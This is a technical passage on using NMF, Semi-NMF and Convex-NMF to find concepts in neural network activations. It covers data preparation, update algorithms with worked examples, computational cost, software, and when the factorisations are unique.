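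$$A_+ \approx ZD_1,\quad A_- \approx ZD_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A = A_+ - A_- \approx Z(D_1 - D_2).$$

The result is a Semi-NMF solution, since *Z* is non-negative and *D*₁ − *D*₂ can have either sign, but it is generally not the best one, because NMF on split data penalises cancellation. Suppose one concept raises a neuron by 3, another lowers it by 2, and an input contains both. The neuron's activation is 1, which splitting records as (1, 0), but the two atoms add up to (3, 2). This penalises the correct answer in the residual stream, where contributions of opposite sign are summed. The penalty may be desirable where cancellation would only make the atoms harder to interpret. Splitting therefore seems the most defensible of the four, although it doubles the number of columns.

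### What a row stands for

Collins and colleagues use one row per position in the image. They stack the rows of all the images and call the result a "bag of features" because the spatial order is lost. An atom therefore can't represent an arrangement such as an eye above a mouth unless the network has encoded it in the channels at a single position. But the images can differ in size, and if we record where each row came from, we can reshape a column of *Z* into a map for each image.

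The squared error is a sum over rows, so content that covers many positions has more influence on the factorisation. Collins and colleagues observe that a single atom may capture the background rather than the object.

Rows can also stand for larger units, such as the crops that CRAFT uses or the tubelets (regions of a video that extend over time) in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. Averaging over a whole image discards all location information and can also create an ambiguity that the original data did not have. If some positions respond only to ears and others only to eyes, the position-level matrix contains nearly pure rows such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the averages contain only mixtures such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), as in the earlier example.

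For text, Jourdan and colleagues consider whole texts, sentences of at least six words, and clauses. They reject excerpts of one or two words because their meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything. This is a good reason not to feed the model isolated words, but a weaker objection to using one row per token of a longer passage, as Shafran and colleagues do. By the middle of a transformer, attention has brought information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. A token's row can therefore reflect a whole phrase, though identifying the phrase requires reading the surrounding text.

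### One class or a broad dataset

Jourdan and colleagues factorise only excerpts from texts that the model assigns to one class, so positive and negative reviews each get their own dictionary. Selecting texts by the model's prediction rather than the true label includes those it misclassified, which makes sense if the aim is to explain the model's decisions. Collins and colleagues also use narrow sets, made up of photographs of the same subject, and find recognisable parts with as few as five images.

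A narrow dataset makes rare concepts more likely to get their own atoms. A concept's weight in the squared error depends on how many rows contain it and how strongly, so the factorisation of a broad dataset may not assign an atom to a pattern found in only one class out of a thousand. In a dataset restricted to that class, the same pattern may be among the most common.

The drawback is that a dictionary learned from one class isn't enough to tell whether its atoms are specific to that class. An atom for "grass" learned from pictures of cows might be just as strong in pictures of sheep, and checking this requires computing its codes on other classes. The choice of data also limits which concepts can appear. This matters especially for the dataset of Shafran and colleagues, who had a language model write 200 sentences around 20 chosen concepts.

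### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts each column's average. It is standard before PCA, but it puts negative entries into every column that isn't constant, so NMF can't be used even on a ReLU layer. It also moves the tip of the cone to the average input, so the codes measure departures from the average. Because codes can't be negative, the model needs another atom pointing the opposite way to represent an input with less of a concept than usual.

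For Convex-NMF the consequence is more drastic. Centring the three-input matrix from the first section, whose columns all average 2, gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\0&0&3\\3&5&3\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-2\\-2&-2&1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second and third rows now add up to (−1, 1, 2), the opposite of the first. Centred rows always sum to zero, so the opposite of any row is the sum of the others. The cone of the data therefore contains every direction that the rows span. Requiring the atoms to lie in that cone no longer excludes anything useful, and the best Convex-NMF has the same error as the best Semi-NMF. The formal argument, which resembles one by Gillis and Kumar, is that adding the same constant to all the weights in a row of *W* leaves the atom unchanged and can make every weight non-negative. An algorithm that starts from K-means may still stop at atoms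 close to the data, but the constraint no longer forces it to. Anyone who chooses Convex-NMF to keep atoms near real activations should probably leave the data uncentred.

Scaling is milder than centring. Dividing each column by its standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, preserves the signs and stretches the cone of the data along the axes. This weights the squared errors so that low-variance neurons count as much as high-variance ones, which helps if the low-variance neurons carry information and hurts if they carry mostly noise. Dividing each row by its length leaves the cone unchanged but gives inputs with small activations as much influence as inputs with large ones. Full standardisation includes centring, so it has all the effects of centring.

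### A few very large activations

Some transformers produce massive activations, values far above the rest that occur in a few dimensions at a few positions. They seem to depend little on the input and to serve the model's internal processing, for instance by giving attention heads a fixed token to attend to. A squared-error fit gives them enormous weight. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the longest patch vector in the vision model DINOv2 was 57 times as long as the median one. The same percentage error therefore adds over 3,000 times as much to the squared error on that patch as on the median one.

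As a result, a single principal component, the first, held 96.2% of the variance in the patch activations they recorded from the model's ninth layer. Let *w* be this component's share of the variance, *u*₁ the unexplained share along it, and *u*<sub>rest</sub> the unexplained share of everything else, which Delisle and Tan call content. Then

$$1 - R^2 = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}.$$

The sparse autoencoders reconstructed the first component almost perfectly but left 0.343 of the variance in the content unexplained. The content makes up only 3.8% of the total variance, so this error is 0.013 of the total. The reported R² would be 0.987, although R² for the content alone is 0.66.

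A version of DINOv2 trained with registers, extra tokens that hold such internal values, showed no such gap. The first component's share fell to 4%, and the unexplained share was 0.428 overall and 0.441 on content. The autoencoders for the two models differ much less on content than in overall R², which was 0.99 for the original model and 0.57 for the version with registers. These runs used only 640 small images, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger datasets.

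These experiments all used sparse autoencoders, but the formula holds for any reconstruction, so R² can be inflated in matrix factorisation too. With 96.2% of the variance along one line, Semi-NMF could reach an R² of 0.96 with two atoms that describe hardly any image content. The effect of massive activations on the remaining atoms is less certain, because this inference relies on the squared-error objective that both methods share. In the autoencoders, the most important features often differed between training runs, which Delisle and Tan attribute to the lack of a penalty on large codes. When they added this penalty on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Semi-NMF has no such penalty by default, so it may be unstable in the same way.

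They also compared several preparations on language models. The table gives the unexplained share of content, measured in the original units, for autoencoders limited to about 64 coefficients per token. They centred the data in every run.

| Preparation | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Removing the first component | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
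| Normalising each token's vector | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |

Whitening rescales the principal components to nearly equal variance. Whitening the activations and removing their first principal component both help a lot on Qwen, where that component holds 99.9% of the variance, but make little difference elsewhere. Both produce mixed signs, so they work only with Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF. The columns of a whitened matrix also no longer correspond to single neurons.

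Dropping these rows avoids the side effects and keeps NMF available. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cut the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen it remained at 99.7%. A more general rule is to drop every row more than ten times the median length. Delisle and Tan found that autoencoders trained this way did about as well as before on ordinary tokens in three of the four models, but worse in Qwen, where the unexplained content rose from 0.278 to 0.343. The autoencoders failed badly on the tokens left out of training, which is a problem for putting the reconstruction back into the model but not for finding concepts in ordinary inputs. With any preparation, recomputing R² without the first component is useful because the overall figure can hide a poor fit to everything else.

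## Computing the factorisation

The squared error ‖*A* − *ZD*‖² is not convex in *Z* and *D* together, so an algorithm that only ever reduces the error can stop at a poor solution. The error is convex in either matrix when the other is fixed. Most methods therefore alternate between improving the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed.

### Multiplicative updates for NMF

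Lee and Seung multiply every entry by a non-negative factor, so no entry can become negative:

$$Z \leftarrow Z \odot \frac{AD^{\top}}{ZDD^{\top}}, \qquad D \leftarrow D \odot \frac{Z^{\top}A}{Z^{\top}ZD}.$$

The division in each fraction is entry by entry. *AD*ᵀ holds the inner product of each input with each atom, and *ZDD*ᵀ holds the inner product of each input's reconstruction with each atom. An atom's code grows if its inner product with the input is larger than its inner product with the reconstruction, and stays the same if the two are equal.

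The rule is gradient descent with an unusual step size. Ordinary gradient descent would subtract η(*ZDD*ᵀ − *AD*ᵀ) from the codes, with a small number η. Setting η separately for each code, to the code divided by its entry in *ZDD*ᵀ, gives the rule above. These steps aren't small, so we need a proof that they never increase the error. Lee and Seung construct a second function that equals the error at the current codes and is at least as large everywhere else, so moving to its minimum can't raise the error. Their function is a sum of parabolas, one for each code, which makes the minimum easy to compute. The multiplicative update moves the codes to this minimum. *Lee and Seung (2000)’s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Cho, 2025) gives the proofs in more detail.

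### Updates for Semi-NMF

In Semi-NMF the dictionary has no constraint, so the best one for given codes is the ordinary least-squares solution:

$$D \leftarrow (Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}Z^{\top}A.$$

The matrix to invert is only *k* × *k*. Shafran and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal, which keeps the inversion stable when two atoms have nearly the same codes.

The codes need more care because the inner products can now be negative. Ding and colleagues split a matrix *M* into its positive part *M*⁺ and the size of its negative part *M*⁻, so that *M* = *M*⁺ − *M*⁻, and use

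$$Z \leftarrow Z \odot \sqrt{\frac{(AD^{\top})^{+} + Z\,(DD^{\top})^{-}}{(AD^{\top})^{-} + Z\,(DD^{\top})^{+}}}.$$

The numerator collects the terms that increase a code, and the denominator those that decrease it. The square root comes from the proof, which again uses an upper bound on the error. This time the bound contains logarithms as well as squares, and setting its derivative to zero gives an equation for the square of the new code. The root also makes the steps smaller. When the data and atoms are non-negative, this rule multiplies a code by only 1.1 where Lee and Seung's rule would multiply it by 1.21.

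### Coordinate descent and projected gradient

Coordinate descent solves for the codes of one atom at a time. Write *z<sub>j</sub>* for column *j* of *Z* and *d<sub>j</sub>* for atom *j*. Subtracting the contributions of all the other atoms leaves a residual, and the best non-negative codes for atom *j* are

$$z_j \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\bigl(A - \sum_{i\neq j} z_i d_i\bigr)\,d_j^{\top}}{\lVert d_j\rVert^2}\right).$$

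One sweep does this for all *k* atoms. Gillis and Kumar combine such sweeps with the least-squares dictionary to compute Semi-NMF, and report that 100 to 500 iterations usually give good results. Updating the atoms in the same way for NMF is called hierarchical alternating least squares (HALS).

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient step and sets any negative codes to zero:

$$Z \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; Z - \eta\,(ZDD^{\top} - AD^{\top})\bigr).$$

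The error can't rise if η is at most 1/*L*, where *L* is the largest eigenvalue of *DD*ᵀ. Shafran and colleagues tried this method early in their project and got results comparable to those of multiplicative updates.

### One iteration by hand

Take three inputs, two neurons and two atoms, with these starting codes:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^{\top}Z=\begin{pmatrix}3.5&2.5\\2.5&3.5\end{pmatrix},\quad Z^{\top}A=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&1.5\\1.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

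The least-squares dictionary and its reconstruction are

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad ZD=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&-0.5\\-0.5&2.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two inputs each contribute 0.5 to the squared error and the third contributes 2, for a total of 3. The code update needs two more products:

$$AD^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad DD^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

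For the first code of input 1, the numerator is 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and the denominator is 0 + 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the code shrinks from 1.5 to 1.5 × √(7/7.5) ≈ 1.45. For each code of input 3, the numerator is 2 + 4 = 6 and the denominator is 5, so both codes grow from 1 to about 1.10. With all six codes updated, the error is 2.51. Solving for the dictionary again gives the atoms (2.06, −1.03) and (−1.03, 2.06) and an error of 2.49.

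The table compares this code update with the alternatives, all starting from the same codes and dictionary.

| Code update | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Multiplicative | 1.45, 0.48 | 0.48, 1.45 | 1.10, 1.10 | 2.51 |
| Projected gradient (η = 1/9) | 1.44, 0.44 | 0.44, 1.44 | 1.11, 1.11 | 2.37 |
| One sweep of coordinate descent | 1.40, 0.32 | 0.40, 1.32 | 1.20, 1.36 | 1.73 |
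| Best possible codes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |

The last row reaches zero only because this dictionary happens to be perfect. Still, the multiplicative rule makes the least progress here, and it would only approach the exact zeros in the last row.

### Updates for Convex-NMF

Convex-NMF has to find the weights *W* instead of the atoms. The least-squares dictionary above already has the form *WA*, with *W* = (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ, but some of its weights are negative, which Convex-NMF doesn't allow. In the example, the first atom is 0.67 times input 1, minus 0.33 times input 2, plus 0.17 times input 3.

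Writing *K* = *AA*ᵀ for the table of inner products between inputs, Ding and colleagues use

$$Z \leftarrow Z\odot\sqrt{\frac{K^{+}W^{\top}+ZWK^{-}W^{\top}}{K^{-}W^{\top}+ZWK^{+}W^{\top}}},\qquad
W \leftarrow W\odot\sqrt{\frac{Z^{\top}K^{+}+Z^{\top}ZWK^{-}}{Z^{\top}K^{-}+Z^{\top}ZWK^{+}}}.$$

Convex-NMF starts either from K-means or from an existing NMF or Semi-NMF solution. In the second case, it computes the least-squares weights, sets the negative ones to zero, and adds a fifth of the average positive weight to every entry so that none starts at zero.

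### What a falling error guarantees

Ding and colleagues prove that their updates never increase the error, and state that all these multiplicative algorithms are guaranteed to converge to a local minimum. Lee and Seung had made the same claim for NMF. Gillis and Kumar object that the proof doesn't establish convergence to a local minimum. The error can fall at every step and still level off at a point that isn't stationary, where a small allowed change would reduce the error roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

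This happens most clearly when an entry reaches zero, because a multiplicative rule can't change it after that. Gillis and Kumar call this locking. Suppose the second code of input 3 in the example starts at zero. With the dictionary fixed, the multiplicative rule takes the first code to 0.4 and stops there, leaving an error of 7.2 on that input. Coordinate descent would raise the second code above zero and eventually reach the exact solution, (2, 2).

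Ding and colleagues check their limit against the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a constrained minimum, but they check only that, for every code, either the code or its gradient is zero. The conditions also require that raising a code from zero must not reduce the error, and a locked code can violate this. Their result therefore holds for limits in which every code is positive, or in which every zero code meets this extra requirement.

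Gillis and Kumar also report numerical failures when the denominator is zero. These failures seem to depend partly on how they write the rule. They multiply *DD*ᵀ by the codes and then split the result into positive and negative parts, whereas Ding and colleagues split *DD*ᵀ before multiplying. Ding and colleagues' denominator therefore always includes the code times the squared length of its atom, a term that is positive unless the code or the atom is zero.

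Coordinate descent converges significantly faster than the multiplicative rule and takes almost the same amount of computation per iteration, because both need the same matrix products. Unlike the multiplicative rule, it is also guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, as long as both factors keep full rank. It seems the better default for a new project.

Lu, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that algorithms which keep all entries non-negative throughout tend to stall on plateaus. Their method starts from the SVD, rotates both factors to bring them as close as possible to being non-negative, removes the remaining negative entries and finishes with HALS. On text, image, audio and synthetic data, it reached up to 30% lower error in the same running time than 81 combinations of nine algorithms and nine starting methods.

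They also report that in about 99% of more than 400 experiments, different solvers found factors that were equivalent up to rotation. Solvers that agree in this sense may still give a researcher different atoms to interpret, because a rotation changes the atoms while leaving the reconstruction unchanged.

### How hard the problem is

No known algorithm is both fast and guaranteed to find the best NMF. Vavasis (2008) proved in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* that even deciding whether a non-negative matrix of rank *k* has an exact NMF *ZD* with *k* atoms is NP-hard. An efficient method for all such matrices would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Finding the best approximate NMF is at least as hard, because an algorithm that did so would find an exact factorisation whenever one exists.

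The proof uses the geometry of cones. The cone of the atoms must contain all the data and lie inside the non-negative region. Cutting through the cones turns this into the question of whether some simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions, contains a given set of points and fits inside a given polyhedron. Vavasis builds a case in which the polyhedron is a unit square and the points are (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). Exactly two triangles contain these points and fit inside the square, one pointing left and one pointing right. The choice between them can represent a true-or-false variable, and many such choices combined can encode a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard. The problem is easy for matrices of rank two, because the polyhedron is then an interval.

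Semi-NMF has an odd pattern. Gillis and Kumar show that the exact problem is solvable in polynomial time, using the test of whether all the data lie on one side of a plane. But the approximate problem is NP-hard even with a single atom. For codes *z* of length one, the best atom is *z*ᵀ*A*, and the squared error becomes

$$\lVert A\rVert_F^2 - z^{\top}AA^{\top}z .$$

Without the constraint *z* ≥ 0, the best *z* would be the leading eigenvector of *AA*ᵀ, which is easy to compute. With the constraint, finding the maximum is NP-hard when the inner products have both signs. If *A* has no negative entries, the leading eigenvector can be chosen non-negative, so it also solves the constrained problem.

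A best solution may not exist. Gillis and Kumar give an example with the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Two atoms, (1, δ) and (−1, δ), reconstruct the third input exactly if both its codes are 1/(2δ), and the total error is 2δ². Making δ smaller always reduces the error, but the error can't reach zero, and the codes grow without limit. They consider such cases unlikely in practice. Codes that keep growing while the error hardly changes would be a warning sign. A penalty on the codes prevents this growth if the length of the atoms is also limited.

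These results imply that a low error from one run doesn't prove that no better solution exists, unless it matches the error of the SVD. They are worst-case results, so activations may still be easy to factorise.

### Starting values

Ding and colleagues run K-means first, give each input a code of 1 for its own cluster and 0 for the others, and add 0.2 to every entry. Without that constant, the zeros would stay at zero and the algorithm could never use more than one atom per input. Gillis and Kumar found that the constant helps even with coordinate descent, which can in principle change entries that start at zero.

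Shafran and colleagues compared three initialisations, using multiplicative updates on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The iteration counts are averages over all layers, with standard deviations. The detection score measures how much better an atom matches sentences that express its concept than neutral ones. The steering score, from 0 to 2, measures how well amplifying the atom produces fluent text about its concept.

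| Start | Iterations to convergence | Detection, layer 0 | Detection, layer 31 | Steering, layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1,484 ± 1,202 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| SVD | 2,474 ± 2,068 | 2.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Random | 3,325 ± 2,975 | 2.99 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

A k-means start needs fewer than half as many iterations as a random start, although the counts vary a lot. No start gives consistently better quality, and the differences are small compared with the spread between atoms. All three counts are far above the about 100 iterations that Ding and colleagues report for their own data, so a limit copied from their paper could stop a run much too early.

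The random start described in the appendix of Shafran and colleagues works, but the one in their main text does not. The main text uses a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for the dictionary and a normal distribution for the codes, which would make about half the codes negative. The updates multiply each code by a positive factor, so those codes would stay negative. The appendix instead uses the normal distribution for the dictionary and the uniform one for the codes. If the first step is the least-squares solution, the starting dictionary doesn't matter because that step overwrites it.

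Different ways of starting from an SVD perform very differently. Gillis and Kumar tested two of their own on thousands of artificial matrices. The first takes *k* − 1 SVD directions and adds minus their sum. It did worse than random starts after 100 iterations, despite its guaranteed error bound. The second converts all *k* directions into non-negative codes, exactly if the approximated data lie on one side of a plane and approximately otherwise. It usually needed no more than about ten further iterations. On one set of matrices with 80 atoms, it reached the error of the SVD, while random starts ended on average 5.5% above that error and K-means starts 1.9% above.

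However, the start with the lowest error may not be the best for interpretability. Gillis and Kumar note that their exact conversion usually gives each atom a zero code on only one input, so nearly every input contains nearly every atom. A K-means start gives each input one dominant atom, and a local method may keep some of that structure.

### Making the codes or the atoms sparse

The usual way to get sparse codes is an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the codes to half the squared error. Because the codes are non-negative, the penalty just adds the constant λ to every entry of the gradient:

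$$Z \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; Z - \eta\,(ZDD^{\top} - AD^{\top} + \lambda)\bigr).$$

Coordinate descent subtracts λ from the numerator before dividing. Either way, a code stays at zero unless adding its atom reduces the error faster than it increases the penalty.

The penalty also shrinks the nonzero codes, by different proportions for different inputs. With λ = 1 and the dictionary of the worked example, the best codes for input 1 change from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0), while those for input 3 change from (2, 2) to (1, 1). The codes for input 3 shrink proportionally more because its two atoms partly cancel, so it needs large codes. This helps discourage cancellation, but it makes the penalised codes biased measures of how much of a concept an input contains. Solving for the codes again without the penalty, using only the atoms with nonzero codes, would remove most of that bias.

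To make the atoms sparse instead, Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of each atom's entries, by absolute value, at every step. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per MLP layer, that leaves about 143 neurons per atom. In GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072, they keep 5%, or about 154. They also rescale the codes to length one and adjust the dictionary to compensate. They describe rescaling each token's codes, but the product of dictionary and codes stays unchanged only if one rescales each atom's codes across all tokens.

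Deleting entries after a least-squares step can raise the error, so the guarantee of Ding and colleagues no longer applies to the whole algorithm. Shafran and colleagues call 1% the optimal setting after comparing it with 5% and 10%. For steering, 1% was best or tied for best in all five layers they tested, but for detection, 10% had the highest average in four of six layers. The differences are again small compared with the variation between atoms, so the main reasons to prefer 1% are its steering results and the convenience of smaller groups.

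### Coding a new activation

Once the dictionary is fixed, a new activation vector *a* gets its codes from non-negative least squares:

$$\min_{z\ge 0}\ \lVert a - zD\rVert^2 .$$

Computing the code for one input with the atoms fixed is the code half of the alternating algorithm, applied to one row. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and the solution is unique if the atoms are linearly independent. Each code depends only on its own input, so the codes can be computed in parallel. Coordinate descent is a safe choice. The multiplicative rule also works if every entry of the code starts above zero.

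The inner product and cosine similarity of *a* with each atom measure something different from the code, so they can't replace this step. In the worked example, input 1 equals the first atom, so its code for that atom and its cosine similarity with it are both 1. Input 3 has twice as large a code for that atom but a cosine similarity of only 0.32, because the second atom cancels part of the first. Shafran and colleagues label their atoms from the inputs with the largest codes, then test them on new sentences by cosine similarity so that their scores are comparable with those of other methods. When atoms overlap or cancel, the test measures a slightly different quantity from the one used to label the atoms.

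Searching for codes also takes time. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) timed several decompositions inside the vision model DINOv2 in their paper on *DUNE*, a method for splitting neurons that respond to several concepts. A batch of 256 images took 374 milliseconds in the unmodified model, 387 with a Semi-NMF reconstruction and about 408 to 418 with most sparse autoencoders. But the Semi-NMF timing used placeholder codes, so it leaves out the search that new images would need. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which searches for its codes step by step, took 1,083 milliseconds.

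### Memory and running time

Activations for a million tokens from a layer with 14,336 neurons take up 57 GB in 32-bit numbers. With 100 atoms, the codes add only 0.4 GB. A program doesn't need to hold all of *A* in memory at once, because the least-squares dictionary depends only on *Z*ᵀ*Z* and *Z*ᵀ*A*, which are both sums over inputs. It can load a batch, update its codes, add the batch's contribution to the two sums, and solve for the dictionary after the last batch. This gives the same result as processing everything together. *Disentangling Shared and Target-Enriched Topics via Background-Contrastive Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) uses the same scheme for a variant of NMF with a different error function, updating the codes batch by batch and the dictionary once per pass from the accumulated terms.

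(Ding and colleagues list a term proportional to *n*²*k* in the cost of updating Semi-NMF codes. None of the products in their formula needs it if one computes *DD*ᵀ first, so the cost grows only linearly with the number of inputs.)

A large number of atoms can also limit how much data fits in memory. Bağcı and colleagues ran Semi-NMF with projected gradient descent and an ℓ₁ penalty, and GPU memory restricted them to 400,000 image tokens. With 6,144 atoms, eight times the layer's 768 dimensions, the codes take about 10 GB and the gradient takes another 10 GB. The penalty is essential with this many atoms, because 769 are enough to fit any data from this layer exactly.

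Convex-NMF is much more demanding, because *K* has one row and one column per input. For a million tokens, *K* has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 TB, or 8 TB if one stores *K*⁺ and *K*⁻ separately. Each iteration also needs about 500 times as many multiplications as Semi-NMF if the layer has 4,096 dimensions. *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2026) approximates an *n* × *n* similarity table by *ZZ*ᵀ, which is a different problem but has the same bottleneck. A table for 100,000 items fits on a single GPU, but the paper spread one for a million items over 64 GPUs.

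There are three ways around this. If *A* has no negative entries, neither does *K*, so *K*⁻ is zero and one can compute a product such as *Z*ᵀ*K* as (*Z*ᵀ*A*)*A*ᵀ without ever forming *K*. This fails for mixed signs because splitting *K* into two parts requires its individual entries. Projected gradient descent doesn't split anything, and its gradient for the weights is

$$\bigl(Z^{\top}ZD - Z^{\top}A\bigr)A^{\top}, \qquad D = WA,$$

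which needs no matrix larger than *A*, *Z* or *W*. The 4 TB are therefore a cost of the multiplicative algorithm and not of Convex-NMF itself. The third option is to build the atoms from a smaller set of points. With 32,000 cluster centres, the number that Fel and colleagues use for archetypal sparse autoencoders, the table of inner products takes about 4 GB. The atoms are then averages of averages, so tracing one back to individual inputs takes an extra step.

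None of this matters for small datasets. Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences, which probably contain a few thousand tokens, so *K* would take up less than 0.2 GB.

### Software

Overcomplete, a PyTorch library, offers all three methods and can run them on a GPU. The Kempner Institute's documentation page *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)* demonstrates NMF with a HALS solver. Its Semi-NMF page describes a multiplicative solver and a projected-gradient solver, of which only the second supports an ℓ₁ penalty on the codes. That page mistakenly describes the dictionary as non-negative. Convex-NMF has the same two solvers and uses projected gradient by default, which is sensible for large datasets given the memory costs above. The `strict_convex` option, which presumably makes the weights of each atom sum to one, is off by default. The Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF classes both have an `encode`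 function for new data.

Ecco, a library for inspecting language models, offers only NMF. The source code in Ecco's *NMF* places the neurons of the selected layers side by side, sets negative activations to zero and calls scikit-learn's solver with a random start and at most 500 iterations. According to a comment in the code, GPT-2's negative values are small, but this may not be true of a gated model.

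Two general packages may also be useful for ReLU layers. RcppML, an R package, runs on several processor cores and has an optional GPU library. PyTorch NMF uses automatic differentiation to derive multiplicative updates for more complicated models, including convolutional ones.

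## Choosing the number of atoms and checking that the result is not arbitrary

A good fit says little about the atoms if very different atoms would have fitted just as well. For any invertible *k* × *k* matrix *Q*,

$$ZD = (ZQ)(Q^{-1}D),$$

so only the constraints can rule out the alternatives. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, tie the interpretability of NMF to this point. If the data really are sums of certain parts, and only one factorisation fits, then its atoms must be those parts. Two changes are always possible and do no harm: reordering the atoms, and lengthening an atom while shrinking its codes to match. A factorisation is identifiable if these are the only changes that keep both the fit and the constraints.

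### Two neurons and two atoms

If the earlier example of an ear neuron and an eye neuron is reduced to its two extreme inputs, (1, 2) and (2, 1), NMF and Semi-NMF still have many exact solutions. Convex-NMF has only one, in which the atoms are the two inputs.

Now add two more inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which show an ear alone and an eye alone.

| Inputs | NMF | Semi-NMF | Convex-NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
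| (1, 2), (2, 1) | many solutions | many solutions | only (1, 2) and (2, 1) |
| The same, plus (1, 0), (0, 1) | only (1, 0) and (0, 1) | many solutions | only (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The earlier Semi-NMF atoms, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), fit all four inputs. They reconstruct (1, 0) as 3/8 of the first plus 1/8 of the second, so both atoms would appear in the code for a picture that contains only an ear.

The first row also shows that a unique solution can be wrong. If the true parts are the ear and the eye, the only Convex-NMF solution there consists of mixtures. The uniqueness argument covers only exact fits, and an exact Convex-NMF with *k* linearly independent atoms exists only if *k* of the inputs generate the cone of all the others. Real activations will hardly ever satisfy this condition.

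According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022), an exact NMF solution with two atoms is unique if and only if each atom uses some neuron that the other doesn't and occurs in some input without the other. With more atoms, uniqueness still requires that no atom's set of neurons contains another's, and that no atom's set of inputs contains another's, but these conditions are no longer sufficient.

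The proof is short. Suppose a "wheel" atom occurs only in inputs that also contain a "car" atom. Writing *z* for a column of codes and *d* for an atom,

$$z_{\text{car}}\,d_{\text{car}} + z_{\text{wheel}}\,d_{\text{wheel}} = (z_{\text{car}} - \varepsilon z_{\text{wheel}})\,d_{\text{car}} + z_{\text{wheel}}\,(d_{\text{wheel}} + \varepsilon d_{\text{car}}).$$

The new codes are still non-negative for a small enough ε, because every input with a positive wheel code also has a positive car code. NMF can therefore add a bit of car to the wheel atom without changing the reconstruction. This is likely to be a common problem in networks. *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, a 2019 EPFL thesis, found that image classifiers form a hierarchy in which parts break down into sub-parts, and a sub-part will often occur only where the larger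 part does. If an atom's code is never zero, NMF can likewise add a bit of that atom to any other. Both cases are easy to look for in *Z*.

### When NMF finds parts

Lee and Seung showed that NMF finds parts of faces, but not what conditions the data must meet for this to happen. Donoho and Stodden addressed that question in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). They observed that non-negative codes alone never give a unique answer, because any cone that contains the data fits inside a wider one. Requiring a non-negative dictionary as well keeps the cone within the non-negative region, but if the data stay well inside that region, the atoms can still move.

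Their positive result concerns collections of images with three properties:

- Every image is a sum of parts, each in one of several positions.
- Each part in each position lights up some pixel that nothing else lights up.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

"When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?" concludes that NMF with one atom for each part in each position has only one solution. To test this, the paper introduces the Swimmer dataset, 256 stick figures with a fixed torso and four limbs that can each take four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all sixteen limb positions as separate atoms.

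The theorem isn't quite right as stated. Two parts with two positions each make four images, and NMF with four atoms can return those four images. This doesn't happen with Swimmer because its limbs have more positions. Nothing can be subtracted, so an atom can only contribute to images that contain everything in it. An atom with one limb position can contribute to 64 images, while an atom with two can contribute to only 16. The dataset has 256 × 4 = 1,024 limb appearances, and sixteen atoms can cover them all only if each contains a single limb position.

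The torso appears in every image, which violates the conditions for a unique factorisation, and faint copies of it turned up in several of the limb atoms. Each figure has four limbs, each in exactly one position, so adding a quarter-strength torso to all sixteen limb atoms reconstructs the images perfectly, as does adding a full torso to the four atoms of one limb. Anything present in every row of an activation matrix, such as a constant offset, can leak into the atoms in the same way.

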